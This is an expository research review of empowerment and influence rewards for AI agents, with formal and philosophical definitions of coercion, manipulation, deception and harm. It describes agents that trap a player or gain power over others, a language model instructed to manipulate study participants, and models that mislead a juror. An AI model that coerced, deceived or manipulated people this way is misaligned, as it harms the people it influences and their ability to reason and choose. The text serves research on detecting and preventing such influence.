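An agent's empowerment is its control over its own future. An agent can try to increase its own empowerment, raise or lower another agent's empowerment, or gain control over another agent's future, which is called transfer empowerment. These objectives are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite actions.

Suppose again that an influencee wants to get through a wall with two gates. It can end up through the left gate, through the right gate or still outside.

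| Situation | Influencee's empowerment | Influencer's transfer empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both gates are permanently open | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Both gates are open, but the influencer could shut either one | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| The influencer chooses which one gate is open | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The influencee is tied up, and the influencer can carry it through either gate or leave it outside | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

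An influencer that could shut a gate but leaves both open has power over the influencee without reducing the influencee's options. The influencer has the most power when it ties the influencee up, which leaves the influencee with none. An agent that maximized only transfer empowerment would therefore prefer to tie the influencee up, while one that maximized the influencee's empowerment would leave both gates open.

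Neither column measures how well the influencee does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person who has a hidden goal G, takes actions A and brings about a course of events ξ. They prove that

I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

The first quantity is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. The second is the information that flows from the person's actual behaviour into events, and the third is the person's empowerment. So exercised influence can't exceed potential influence here either, and potential influence can be large even when the person doesn't achieve their goal. A prisoner who can set a hundred light switches in any combination has 100 bits of empowerment, but they don't help if the prisoner only wants to leave.

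Another agent's empowerment doesn't measure its success in reaching its goals. If every button in a lift leads to the wrong floor, an observer who knows the wiring can work out where each passenger wanted to go, though none of them gets there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random environments and scored each state by empowerment, by how much events revealed about the person's goal and by the person's ability to attain goals. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. Raising another agent's empowerment is therefore a rough way of helping it, though usually better than raising one's power over it.

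### The game character that kept its victim alive

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, combined all three quantities in a computer-controlled opponent for a simple dungeon game. The player has to reach a goal tile, and the player and the character take turns. On each turn the character scores every available action by the expected value of

0.5 × (its own empowerment) − 0.5 × (the player's empowerment) + 0.1 × (its transfer empowerment over the player)

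and takes the one with the highest score. By default it looks three steps ahead and assumes that the player is equally likely to take any action. It calculates these values exhaustively and doesn't learn from experience.

In many games, losing health does not affect what a character can do until it dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health fell, so that a character at half health failed half the time. Injuring the player then immediately lowered the player's empowerment.

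The transfer term was meant to keep the character somewhere from which it could affect the player. Jaques and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of the influence reward, but describe transfer empowerment as simply making the character stay near the player. That description is incomplete, because the character could also exert power from a distance. In one level, it stood beside a set of triggers that fired turrets at the player far away. The turrets didn't affect the character, so its own empowerment didn't help it choose a trigger. Its transfer empowerment was highest around the triggers for whichever turret could hit the player, and it fired the right ones as the player went past.

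The weights changed how the character behaved. With the default weights and a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own half of a walled arena and shot the player only if the player entered that half. When Guckelsberger and colleagues doubled the weight on reducing the player's empowerment and cut the weight on the character's own empowerment to almost zero, it chased the player and took more risks. If the player was armed too, the character dodged and kept its distance.

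In one level, the player and the character stood on a platform surrounded by lava. Each had four health points and lost one for each step in the lava. When the character could only move, it walked up to the player and blocked its way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every path back to the platform until the player died.

Guckelsberger and colleagues then let the character heal the player by one point per step, an ability normally given to friendly characters. It still pushed the player into the lava. But once the player was close to death, it started healing them at the same rate as the lava did damage. This kept the player alive, but with too little health to get back to the platform.

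The weights help to explain the healing. A dead player has no empowerment, so the term for the player's empowerment favoured letting the player die, while the term for the character's own empowerment favoured keeping the player alive. The character's sensors registered where nearby characters were, so a living player was presumably one more thing it could visibly control. Guckelsberger and colleagues give this explanation, and when they reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, the character let the player die.

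This case involves a combination of objectives, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding influence. The designers had asked for low player empowerment, so the character unsurprisingly trapped the player. They had not asked for the healing, which seems to have come mainly from the character's control over its own surroundings. Transfer empowerment had a weight of only 0.1, which was not enough to save the player once the weight on the character's own empowerment fell. Guckelsberger and colleagues don't report running this level without the transfer term, or with that term alone.

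The study was also exploratory, describing how the character behaved in a handful of hand-built levels without measuring how often each behaviour occurred. Still, the example is a useful warning about any agent that benefits from having others to control. Such an agent has no reason to let them go, but it does have a reason to keep them alive and within reach, which can look like care.

### The companion with the opposite sign

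Two years earlier, *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) used the same approach to create a helpful companion that tried to raise the player's empowerment.

| Weight on | Opponent (2018) | Companion (2016) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character's own empowerment | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The player's empowerment | −0.5 | 0.5 |
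| The character's transfer empowerment over the player | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even when they posed no danger to the companion. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, although its empowerment was low there, and it tended to stand diagonally from the player to avoid blocking the player's path. When enemies threatened both of them, the companion sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die. If the player would only be hurt, the companion saved itself first and then came back to help.

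The companion placed three times as much weight on power over the player as the opponent did, so a character could seek that power and still protect the player. The main difference between the two was the sign of the weight on the player's own empowerment. This resembles the earlier result for r = αe + βc, where the influencer's other incentives determine which of several equally influential acts it chooses. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two characters differed in all three weights and faced different levels.

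Making a good companion took slightly more than reversing the sign. The companion assumed that the player might do anything, including shoot it, so it sometimes treated the player as a threat and would have avoided the player's line of fire. Its designers had to add a rule that it disregard player actions that would probably kill it. They concluded that some such trust is strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They also chose the weights by trial and error, and warned that the same values might not work in another game.

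Lowering another agent's empowerment isn't always hostile either. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016) write the general rule with a plus or minus sign before the empowerment of every other agent, and discuss how the rule might work in art and music. A painting teacher who forbids certain techniques reduces a student's options for a while so that the student masters the rest. They suggest that a drawing program could do the same by offering only thick brushes. In their view, the restriction becomes harmful if it is permanent, and an agent may find it hard to judge when to lift it. These are predictions, and the paper reports no experiments with such agents.

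### Control over one's own future in a shared world

An agent can also hold another back even when its objective doesn't include the other agent. In work by Shah and colleagues, linked pendulums each maximized only their own empowerment. A much stronger pendulum tended to restrain its partner, while evenly matched ones could both end up upright.

The incentive to cooperate was less stable than the result suggests. Both pendulums had high empowerment when upright together, but each generally had less than a dominant pendulum with a much weaker partner. A pendulum that could choose its partner's motor would therefore often do best to choose a weak one. The experiment did not allow this choice, but agents that can disarm or impoverish one another can make a similar one.

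Shah and colleagues then changed only the right pendulum's objective, so that it maximized the left one's empowerment. They explicitly distinguish this from maximizing the right pendulum's own ability to influence the left one's state. The left pendulum could now get upright over a substantially larger range of motor strengths than when both were selfish. Greater motor strength had earlier let one pendulum dominate the other, but making the right motor stronger now widened this range further.

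They also tested a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each moved at a constant speed and tended to line up with its neighbours, but could also steer. When no agent steered, they all soon headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell because each had less control over its own direction. When every agent steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

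In a last experiment, a flock of 100 had one leader, which maximized its own empowerment while the other 99 also maximized the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with one another and, as Shah and colleagues describe it, gave up their freedom to choose a direction so that the leader could be different. Helping one agent gain control can therefore reduce the control that others have. The same problem arises for bystanders when an assistant learns to empower one person.

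None of these agents had an extrinsic reward, so the results show who gained or lost control but not who was better off. The agents also didn't maximize transfer empowerment, which Shah and colleagues leave for future work.

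## Definitions that separate coercion, manipulation and legitimate influence

Suppose a gatekeeper controls two roads out of a town. The left road is shorter and worth 1 to a traveller, who normally takes it. The right road is worth 0.6 to the traveller, but the gatekeeper owns an inn there and gains 1 whenever the traveller goes that way. The gatekeeper could try any of five methods to get the traveller to go right.

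- It informs the traveller, truthfully, that the left road is under water today and worth nothing.
- It bribes the traveller with 0.5 to go right.
- It threatens to fine the traveller 2 for going left.
- It lies that the left road is under water.
- It withholds the left road by keeping that gate shut.

If the gatekeeper uses one of these methods on one day in ten, and the traveller turns right on exactly those days, the gatekeeper earns 3.32 bits of influence reward each time, whichever method it uses. Most people would accept the honest warning but object to the threat and the lie. Philosophers have long argued about what distinguishes them, and some researchers have tried to turn the answers into definitions a computer could check.

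### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion builds on a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if P aims to keep Q from doing A and tells Q that doing A will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing A. Q must also find this claim credible and refrain from A at least partly to avoid the consequence.

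The gatekeeper's fine meets these conditions. The influencer that guarded an apple patch in the earlier example is a harder case because it never announced anything. Its position and past shots may amount to an announcement, but Nozick also requires an aim, and it is less obvious what a learned policy aims at.

A threat and an offer can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life." The usual way to tell them apart is to compare what the recipient gets by refusing, r, with a baseline, b. The proposal is a threat if r < b and an offer otherwise. A traveller who refuses the bribe still gets the baseline of 1, as on any other day, so the bribe is an offer. A traveller who defies the threat gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is below the baseline, so that proposal is a threat.

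The difficulty is choosing b. Suppose the gatekeeper will open the left gate only for a toll of 0.2. A traveller who refuses has to go right and gets 0.6. The toll demand is a threat if the gate is normally open (b = 1) and an offer if it is normally shut (b = 0.6).

Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events," which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He illustrated this ambiguity with a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, then one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, critics objected to giving the recipient's preferences this role. If preferences always determined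 the baseline, an electricity company would be coercing its customers by cutting off those who don't pay, since they would prefer free electricity.

Alan Wertheimer (1987) argued that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought the right baseline for judging whether the recipient is worse off depends on what is at issue in the claim of coercion.

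Legitimate force is a problem for accounts of coercion based on what people are owed. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" threatens nothing wrongful, so on these accounts the officer isn't coercing anyone. Kiener reports that opponents find this implausible. They would say that the officer and a robber both coerce, but only the officer is justified.

But a baseline of what usually happens has a serious weakness when the influencer is a learning agent, because the influencer can change what usually happens. If the gatekeeper keeps the left gate shut for long enough, b falls from 1 to 0.6. The gatekeeper can then demand its toll of 0.2, and paying leaves the traveller 0.2 above b. A program that used the traveller's past average as the baseline would therefore classify this demand as a generous offer.

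David Zimmerman's alternative handles this case by comparing the proposal with what the recipient could have had if the proposer had not specially interfered. His example is an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The influencer that cut down the influencee's apple tree was like this employer, because its dispensers improved only on the shortage it had caused.

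### Bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

A threatened traveller can still reason well, since turning right is the best response to the fine. But manipulation is usually thought to interfere with the reasoning itself. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) groups the main accounts of manipulation under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

If manipulation is defined as influence that literally bypasses reason, the definition covers very little. It would include subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine, but not guilt trips, because the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. A looser definition that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

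*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Coercion, like honest persuasion, is usually done openly. By this definition, the gatekeeper's lie counts as manipulation, but its use of a fine doesn't.

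Nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden, because their targets can easily see them. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt tempting and guilting are usually failed attempts to be covert. That may be true of some guilt trips, but a teenager nagging for a phone isn't trying to hide anything.

Trickery accounts focus on what the manipulator puts into the target's mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or excessive attention to something unimportant. Defenders of these accounts disagree about whose standard determines whether the belief, emotion or attention is faulty. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks the left road is dry but says it is under water to get the traveller to the inn, and the road happens to be under water. The belief it has planted is false by the gatekeeper's own standard but true in fact.

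On pressure accounts, the manipulator applies pressure too mild to count as coercion, such as sulking. A fine of 0.5 would be enough to divert the traveller, because it would lower the left road's value from 1 to 0.5. A fine of 2 would lower it to −1. The pressure becomes coercion somewhere between these two fines, but we can't tell where from the arithmetic.

Robert Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition of manipulation, arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging makes a mistake by acting against their own better judgement. By this definition, the small fine wouldn't be manipulative, because taking a fine into account is not a mistake. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any set of conditions can define manipulation, and treats it as a cluster of features, of which a particular case may have more or fewer.

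Most of these accounts don't require the target to be worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a friend who manipulates someone into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. She is better off, but an honest method would still have been preferable. A measure based only on whether influence helps or harms the target would therefore miss some manipulation.

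### Drawing the situation as a causal game

Stating such ideas precisely requires a model of both what causes what and what each agent wants. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides one, called a structural causal game. It is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what directly affects what. Chance events and payoffs follow fixed rules that take some random inputs, but a decision has no rule until the agent making it adopts a policy.

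In the gatekeeper's game, the chance event is whether the left road floods. The gatekeeper sees whether it floods, then acts. The traveller sees the act but not the flood, then chooses a road. The payoffs depend on the flood, the act and the choice.

Interventions and counterfactuals can give different results in the model. Suppose the left road floods on one day in ten, the gatekeeper always warns of a flood, and the traveller takes silence to mean that the road is dry. Under an intervention that forces the gatekeeper to stay silent on a random day, the traveller would go left and average 0.9. A counterfactual starts from what actually happened. If the road flooded today and the gatekeeper gave a warning, silence today would have left the traveller with 0, because changing only the gatekeeper's act leaves the flood in place.

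Whether an act does harm can depend on which conventions the agents have settled into, because each agent's best policy depends on the other's. Suppose the gatekeeper had no inn and just wanted the traveller to do well. In one Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, the traveller trusts warnings. In another, the traveller ignores them and always goes left. A forced false warning would leave the traveller 0.4 worse off in the first equilibrium and no worse off in the second. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

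### A formal test of intention

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave a causal definition of intention in 2018. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues restate it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024): an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it chose its policy to influence the variable concerned, the outcome is possible under that policy, and no other possible outcome would be better for the agent.

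Ward and colleagues object that, under the older definition, an agent may intend something it can't affect. Their example is a recommender that earns reward while a user watches. It would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't cause that. By the older definition, the recommender intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps but not the viewing that its recommendations produce.

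In their own definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In symbols, the policy π and an alternative π̂ must satisfy

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y held in circumstances W at the values it takes under π]

where U is the agent's total payoff, Y is a set of outcomes and W is a set of ways that chance events could turn out. Both sets must be as small as possible, meaning that the inequality fails if anything is removed from them. This keeps out side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the neighbour's car, because guaranteeing its destruction would give him no reason to put away the matches.

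Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to one decision, so applying it to the gatekeeper means treating the traveller's policy as fixed. When the gatekeeper threatens, it gets 1 from the inn. It would also get 1 if it did nothing and the traveller were certain to go right, so it intends the detour. By the same reasoning, it intends the detour in the other four cases, including the honest warning.

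The traveller's loss of 0.4 is a side effect of the gatekeeper's threat, like the neighbour's car, and not something the gatekeeper intends. Even if the traveller were certain to lose 0.4, the gatekeeper would still do better by threatening than by doing nothing, because without the threat the traveller would go left and the gatekeeper would get nothing from the inn. Lawyers have a broader category, indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Without a similar category, a test for intended harm would miss almost any agent that coerces others for profit.

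In a single step, the influence reward c depends on the probabilities in the influencee's policy, not on which action the influencee then takes. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. No such path runs through the influencee's action, so an influencer rewarded only with c for one step doesn't intend that action. Over several steps it might, because where the influencee goes affects later rewards. If the diagram included the influencee's tendency to respond as a separate variable, the influencer could intend to change that tendency.

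An observer who doesn't know an agent's payoffs can use a behavioural version of the test by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this gives the same answers as the original test if the agent always responds optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They apply it to agents trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When other researchers put the coin in front of such an agent, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did.

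The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It is much more likely that GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

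### Deception and counterfactual harm in symbols

Definitions of deception usually build on intention. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, give one on which an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to have a false belief that it does not itself hold. Write B_S(φ) for "the speaker believes φ" and B_L(φ) for "the listener believes φ." The speaker deceives the listener about φ when it intentionally causes B_L(φ) and

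B_L(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B_S(φ)

In words, the listener believes φ, φ is false and the speaker doesn't believe it. The lying gatekeeper meets every condition. It intends the false belief as a means, because it could stay silent if the traveller already believed the left road was under water. A gatekeeper that threatened a fine it couldn't collect would both threaten and deceive.

The condition on the speaker's belief excludes honest mistakes, but it may also exclude false claims from a model that can no longer tell what is true. When the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues believed claims they had invented, they did not deceive the juror under this definition, although they misled the juror just as badly.

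An experimenter can't ask a simulated agent what it believes, but can look for signs of belief in its behaviour. The deceived traveller goes right, as it would if it knew that the left road was under water, and it would go left if it knew that the road was dry. The threatened traveller also goes right, but would do so even if it knew that the left road was dry. So the test distinguishes the lie from the threat, although both produce the same action.

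For harm, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, quote a definition from Richens and colleagues, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. One way to write this is

h = E[ max(0, u(ā) − u(a)) ]

where u(a) is the person's payoff after the actual action a, and u(ā) is what the payoff would have been after a default action ā. The average is over what might have happened, given what did. Taking the maximum with zero means that a benefit on one occasion doesn't cancel a harm on another. An act that gains someone 1 half the time and loses them 1 half the time has an average effect of zero but a harm of 0.5.

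If the default is doing nothing, the lie and the threat each cause a harm of 0.4, and the honest warning and the bribe cause none. The harm caused by an omission depends on which default is used. Suppose the gatekeeper knows about a flood and says nothing, so the traveller walks into it and gets 0. The gatekeeper's silence causes a harm of 0.6 if the default is a warning, and none if the default is silence.

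A simple comparison of this kind can also fail when something else would have caused the same harm. If a second gatekeeper would have shut the left gate anyway, the traveller would have been no better off had the first left it open, so the formula assigns no harm to the gatekeeper that actually shut it.

### Two checklists applied to the gatekeeper

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single definition of manipulation. They describe four axes along which definitions vary.

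A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, which distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident of exploration. Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Harm is measured against what would have happened otherwise, and Carroll and colleagues stress that deciding which changes are harmful involves value judgements.

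They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, and people who know about it and don't assent are being coerced. A bribe is hard to classify this way, because the traveller knows about the payment and accepts it happily, but nobody has persuaded it that the right road is better.

All five of the gatekeeper's methods involve incentive and intent, because each one brings customers to the inn. Only the lie is also clearly both covert and harmful.

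Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues instead treat influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and they list such properties under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Agency covers influence that removes options, attaches drawbacks or offers to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist. Exogeneity covers influence that serves someone else's interests or gives one group power over another. The listed properties are reasons for suspicion but don't prove wrongdoing. A salary, for example, is a conditional offer but is usually acceptable.

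The table applies the definitions to the gatekeeper, assuming that the traveller knows about the inn and believes what it hears.

| Method | Threat (r < b) | Gatekeeper leaves only one acceptable road | Hidden influence | Deception | Counterfactual harm | SHAPE concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | No | No | No | No | 0 | None on agency or secrecy |
| Bribes | No | No | No | No | 0 | Conditional offer |
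| Threatens | Yes | Yes | No | Only if bluffing | 0.4 | Conditional cost, harm |
| Lies | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | Secrecy, harm |
| Withholds | No, unless it sets a condition | Yes | Only if the traveller doesn't know who shut the gate | No | 0.4 if the default is open, 0 if shut | Removed option, possibly harm |

The definitions agree most about the honest warning. Even there, SHAPE raises a question about exogeneity, because the warning also benefits the inn. If the traveller didn't know about the inn, the warning would also involve secrecy of intent, even though every word was true.

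The definitions differ most on withholding. An agent that shuts a gate without attaching a condition has not made a proposal, so Nozick's account does not apply. But shutting the gate is coercion under a definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, because it limits the other agent's acceptable choices to one.

Small changes to the other cases would give more examples where the columns differ. If the left road had bandits on it that day, the gatekeeper's lie about a flood would still be deception, but it would cause no counterfactual harm. The fine would still be a threat even if it kept the traveller off a bridge that was about to collapse. The gatekeeper could also mislead without lying, by mentioning only that the left road has flooded many times before. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of discouraging someone from flying by telling them about real plane crashes.

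### Measuring manipulation by a language model

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) apply a definition of this kind in a large Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influencing people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason." They distinguish process harm, which they say is present in every attempt, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

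In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro argued for a given position on public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one condition, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive and had no instruction to manipulate. A control group read cards that were also slanted towards one side.

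Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions of Gemini changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the two versions' effects didn't differ significantly, even though one used the tactics in more than three times as many replies.

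That is good evidence that counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects, at least on policy. The results elsewhere were mixed. In the health experiments, for instance, more people reversed their view when Gemini was instructed to manipulate than in either of the other groups. But the measure of effects includes changes of mind that came from good arguments, and it doesn't show whether anyone ended up worse off. The funds and supplements were fictional, and inflicting real harm on the participants would have been unethical.

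### What a training program could calculate

In a simulation, a program could calculate counterfactual harm almost exactly. It would save the state of the game, let the influencer act, then rerun the step from the saved state with the default action and the same random numbers. But it would need access to the influencee's payoffs, which the influence reward was designed not to require. Outside a simulation, nobody can rerun events, so the comparison depends on a model of what would have happened.

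Intention can be tested, but the test takes a lot of computation. Twenty candidate outcomes form more than a million sets, and for each set the program has to compute how the agent would behave if those outcomes were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every set is infeasible in practice, but a designer could still test a few outcomes of particular interest, such as a false belief. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which variables belong in the diagram, and the single-step result for the influence reward shows how much can depend on that choice.

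A program might also be able to detect hidden influence. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, from Alan Strudler, describes manipulation as influence that works only because the target is unaware of how it works. This suggests a test in which the influencer's policy is revealed to the target to see whether the influence still works. The bribe and the threat would still work, but the lie would not. The test is harder to run with people. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system's designers may not understand what it is doing, and that asking people whether a system has changed them can prompt them to say yes.

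The program would still need someone to choose the default action and decide how bad an option must be to count as unacceptable. Suppose the gatekeeper built the left road at its own expense and now keeps it shut. Without the gatekeeper there would be no left road, and the traveller would get 0.6, as it does now, so by this comparison shutting the road does it no harm. If the traveller has a right to use the road, shutting it leaves the traveller 0.4 worse off. The simulation would provide both comparisons, but choosing between them requires a view about property and rights of way.

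## Rewarding only influence that benefits the other agent

A designer can make the reward distinguish helpful from harmful influence by measuring how much the influencee gains instead of how much its behaviour changes. Jaques and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that an agent might acquire something like empathy if it worked out how each of its possible actions would affect another agent's value function, which estimates the total future reward that agent will receive. Other researchers have since built several versions of this idea. These versions can distinguish help from harm in simple cases, but all of them can fail, and most need information that the influence reward doesn't require.

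### Measuring the effect on the other agent's return

Let Q(s, x) be the total reward the influencee can expect after the influencer takes action x in situation s. If x₀ is a default action, such as leaving the gates alone, the designer can replace c in r = αe + βc with

d = Q(s, x) − Q(s, x₀)

d is +1 in the opening case, where both gates are shut by default, and −0.5 in the toll case, where both are open by default. The influence reward was 1 bit in both cases.

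Penalizing harm to the influencee doesn't always prevent it. An influencer that keeps the toll receives 0.5α − 0.5β, which is still positive if α is larger than β. The designer has to give the influencee's losses at least as much weight as the influencer's gains.

Published versions compare the outcome with an average over the influencer's own options instead of a fixed default:

v = Q(s, x) − Σ p(x′ | s) Q(s, x′), summed over every possible action x′

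This has a similar structure to the influence reward, with returns in place of probabilities, and has the same weakness. If the influencer always acts on one gate or the other, the influencee gets the same payoff either way, so v is 0 in both the opening and toll cases. If the influencer does nothing 20% of the time, v is +0.2 for opening a gate and −0.1 for taking a toll, so the signs are again correct.

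Because v compares each of the influencer's actions with their average, it always averages to zero over those actions. A learner at the gates can still discover that opening one earns more than doing nothing, but v gives it no reason to go there, since its expected net reward at the gates is zero. If each action were compared with a fixed default instead, an influencer that opens a gate every time would earn +1 every time.

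*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) compared a value-based reward with one based on mutual information. Two agents had to reach a particular room in a maze with three inner doors. An agent could hold a door open for its partner by standing on a switch, but only one door led to the reward. After 7,400 training updates, the agents rewarded for mutual information still treated the three doors alike. The agents with the value-based reward had learned to favor the useful door, and they did better at the task. In tasks where every interaction was useful, the mutual-information reward worked better.

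This is good evidence that a value-based reward can filter out pointless influence. It is weaker evidence that such a reward can filter out harmful influence, because the two agents shared the task reward and neither could gain by making the other worse off.

The reward that Wang and colleagues used in training was also an approximation. Leaving out discounting and a curiosity bonus, it was

(1 − p̄ / p) V

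where V is the value of the influencee's new position, p is the probability of reaching that position given what the influencer did, and p̄ is the same probability averaged over the influencer's options. Suppose the influencee is on a spot worth 1, and 10% of the time the influencer shoves it to a spot worth 0.5. A shove earns (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.45, while leaving the influencee alone earns (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1. The exact difference, v, is −0.45 for the shove. The approximation gets the sign wrong because it counts only the position the influencee reached and ignores the better one it lost. A shared task reward would discourage shoving, but a selfish influencer might learn to do it.

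### Shutting the gates in order to reopen them

An influencer might also create a problem so that it can earn a reward for solving it. Suppose the influencee goes through the wall once a day and gains 1 each time, as long as a gate is open. Both gates start open. The influencer shuts them for 50 days and then reopens them, which costs the influencee 50. What the influencer earns depends on how the designer measures benefit. (The table leaves out discounting.)

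| What the designer rewards | Day the gates shut | Each later day they stay shut | Day they reopen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvements since the day before, ignoring losses | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Any change since the day before, up or down | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Difference from having both gates open | −1 | −1 | 0 | −50 |

If the designer rewards improvements and ignores losses, the influencer gains reward every time it shuts the gates and reopens them. Counting losses removes that gain, but the influencer then has little incentive to reopen the gates quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, reopening them after 50 days is worth about 0.6 at the time they shut. The influencer therefore loses only about 0.4 while the influencee loses 50, so a modest bribe from someone else would make the closure worthwhile.

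Comparing each day with a fixed default works much better. Subtracting a constant from the influencee's payoff doesn't change which action earns the most, so this amounts to rewarding the influencer for the influencee's payoff. But the influencer must not be able to change the default. If the default is the state of the gates when the influencee arrives, an influencer that gets there first can shut them. It then earns +1 a day for opening them, when it would have earned nothing for leaving them open.

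### Judging influence by the team's score

The PMIC method of Li and colleagues avoids estimating how each action affects each agent. It sorts whole games by the team's score. A game goes into a good collection if it beats both the recent average and the lowest score already there, and into a bad collection otherwise. Two neural networks then estimate the mutual information between the state of the game and the agents' joint action, one from each collection. At every step, the agents' reward increases by

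w₁I₊ − w₂I₋

where I₊ is the estimate from good games, I₋ is the estimate from bad games, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The agents therefore earn more for coordinating as they did in good games and less for coordinating as they did in bad ones.

The behavior this reward encourages depends on how the training games are sorted. In the animal rescue game, Li and colleagues trained the I₊ network only on games where both agents had chosen the most valuable animal, and new agents quickly learned to do the same. When they trained the network on games where both had chosen the least valuable animal, new agents settled on that one.

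Yu and colleagues object to judging influence by whole games, because a good game can contain bad moves. Their method, MAGIC, judges each step separately. It multiplies an agent's influence on its teammates by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the step turned out better for the team than expected. On six StarCraft combat maps, MAGIC won 86.0% of games on average. PMIC won 69.4%, less than the 73.3% for a standard learner with no influence bonus.

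On three of the maps, the average win rate rose from 75.6% for the standard learner to 84.4% with ungated influence and 88.8% with the gate. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding influence of any kind, presumably because teammates with a common goal have little reason to harm one another. The gate can't go below zero, so an agent that exerts harmful influence can lose its bonus but gets no further penalty. Because the gate depends on how the whole team does at each step, an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still earn a bonus if the others do well at that moment.

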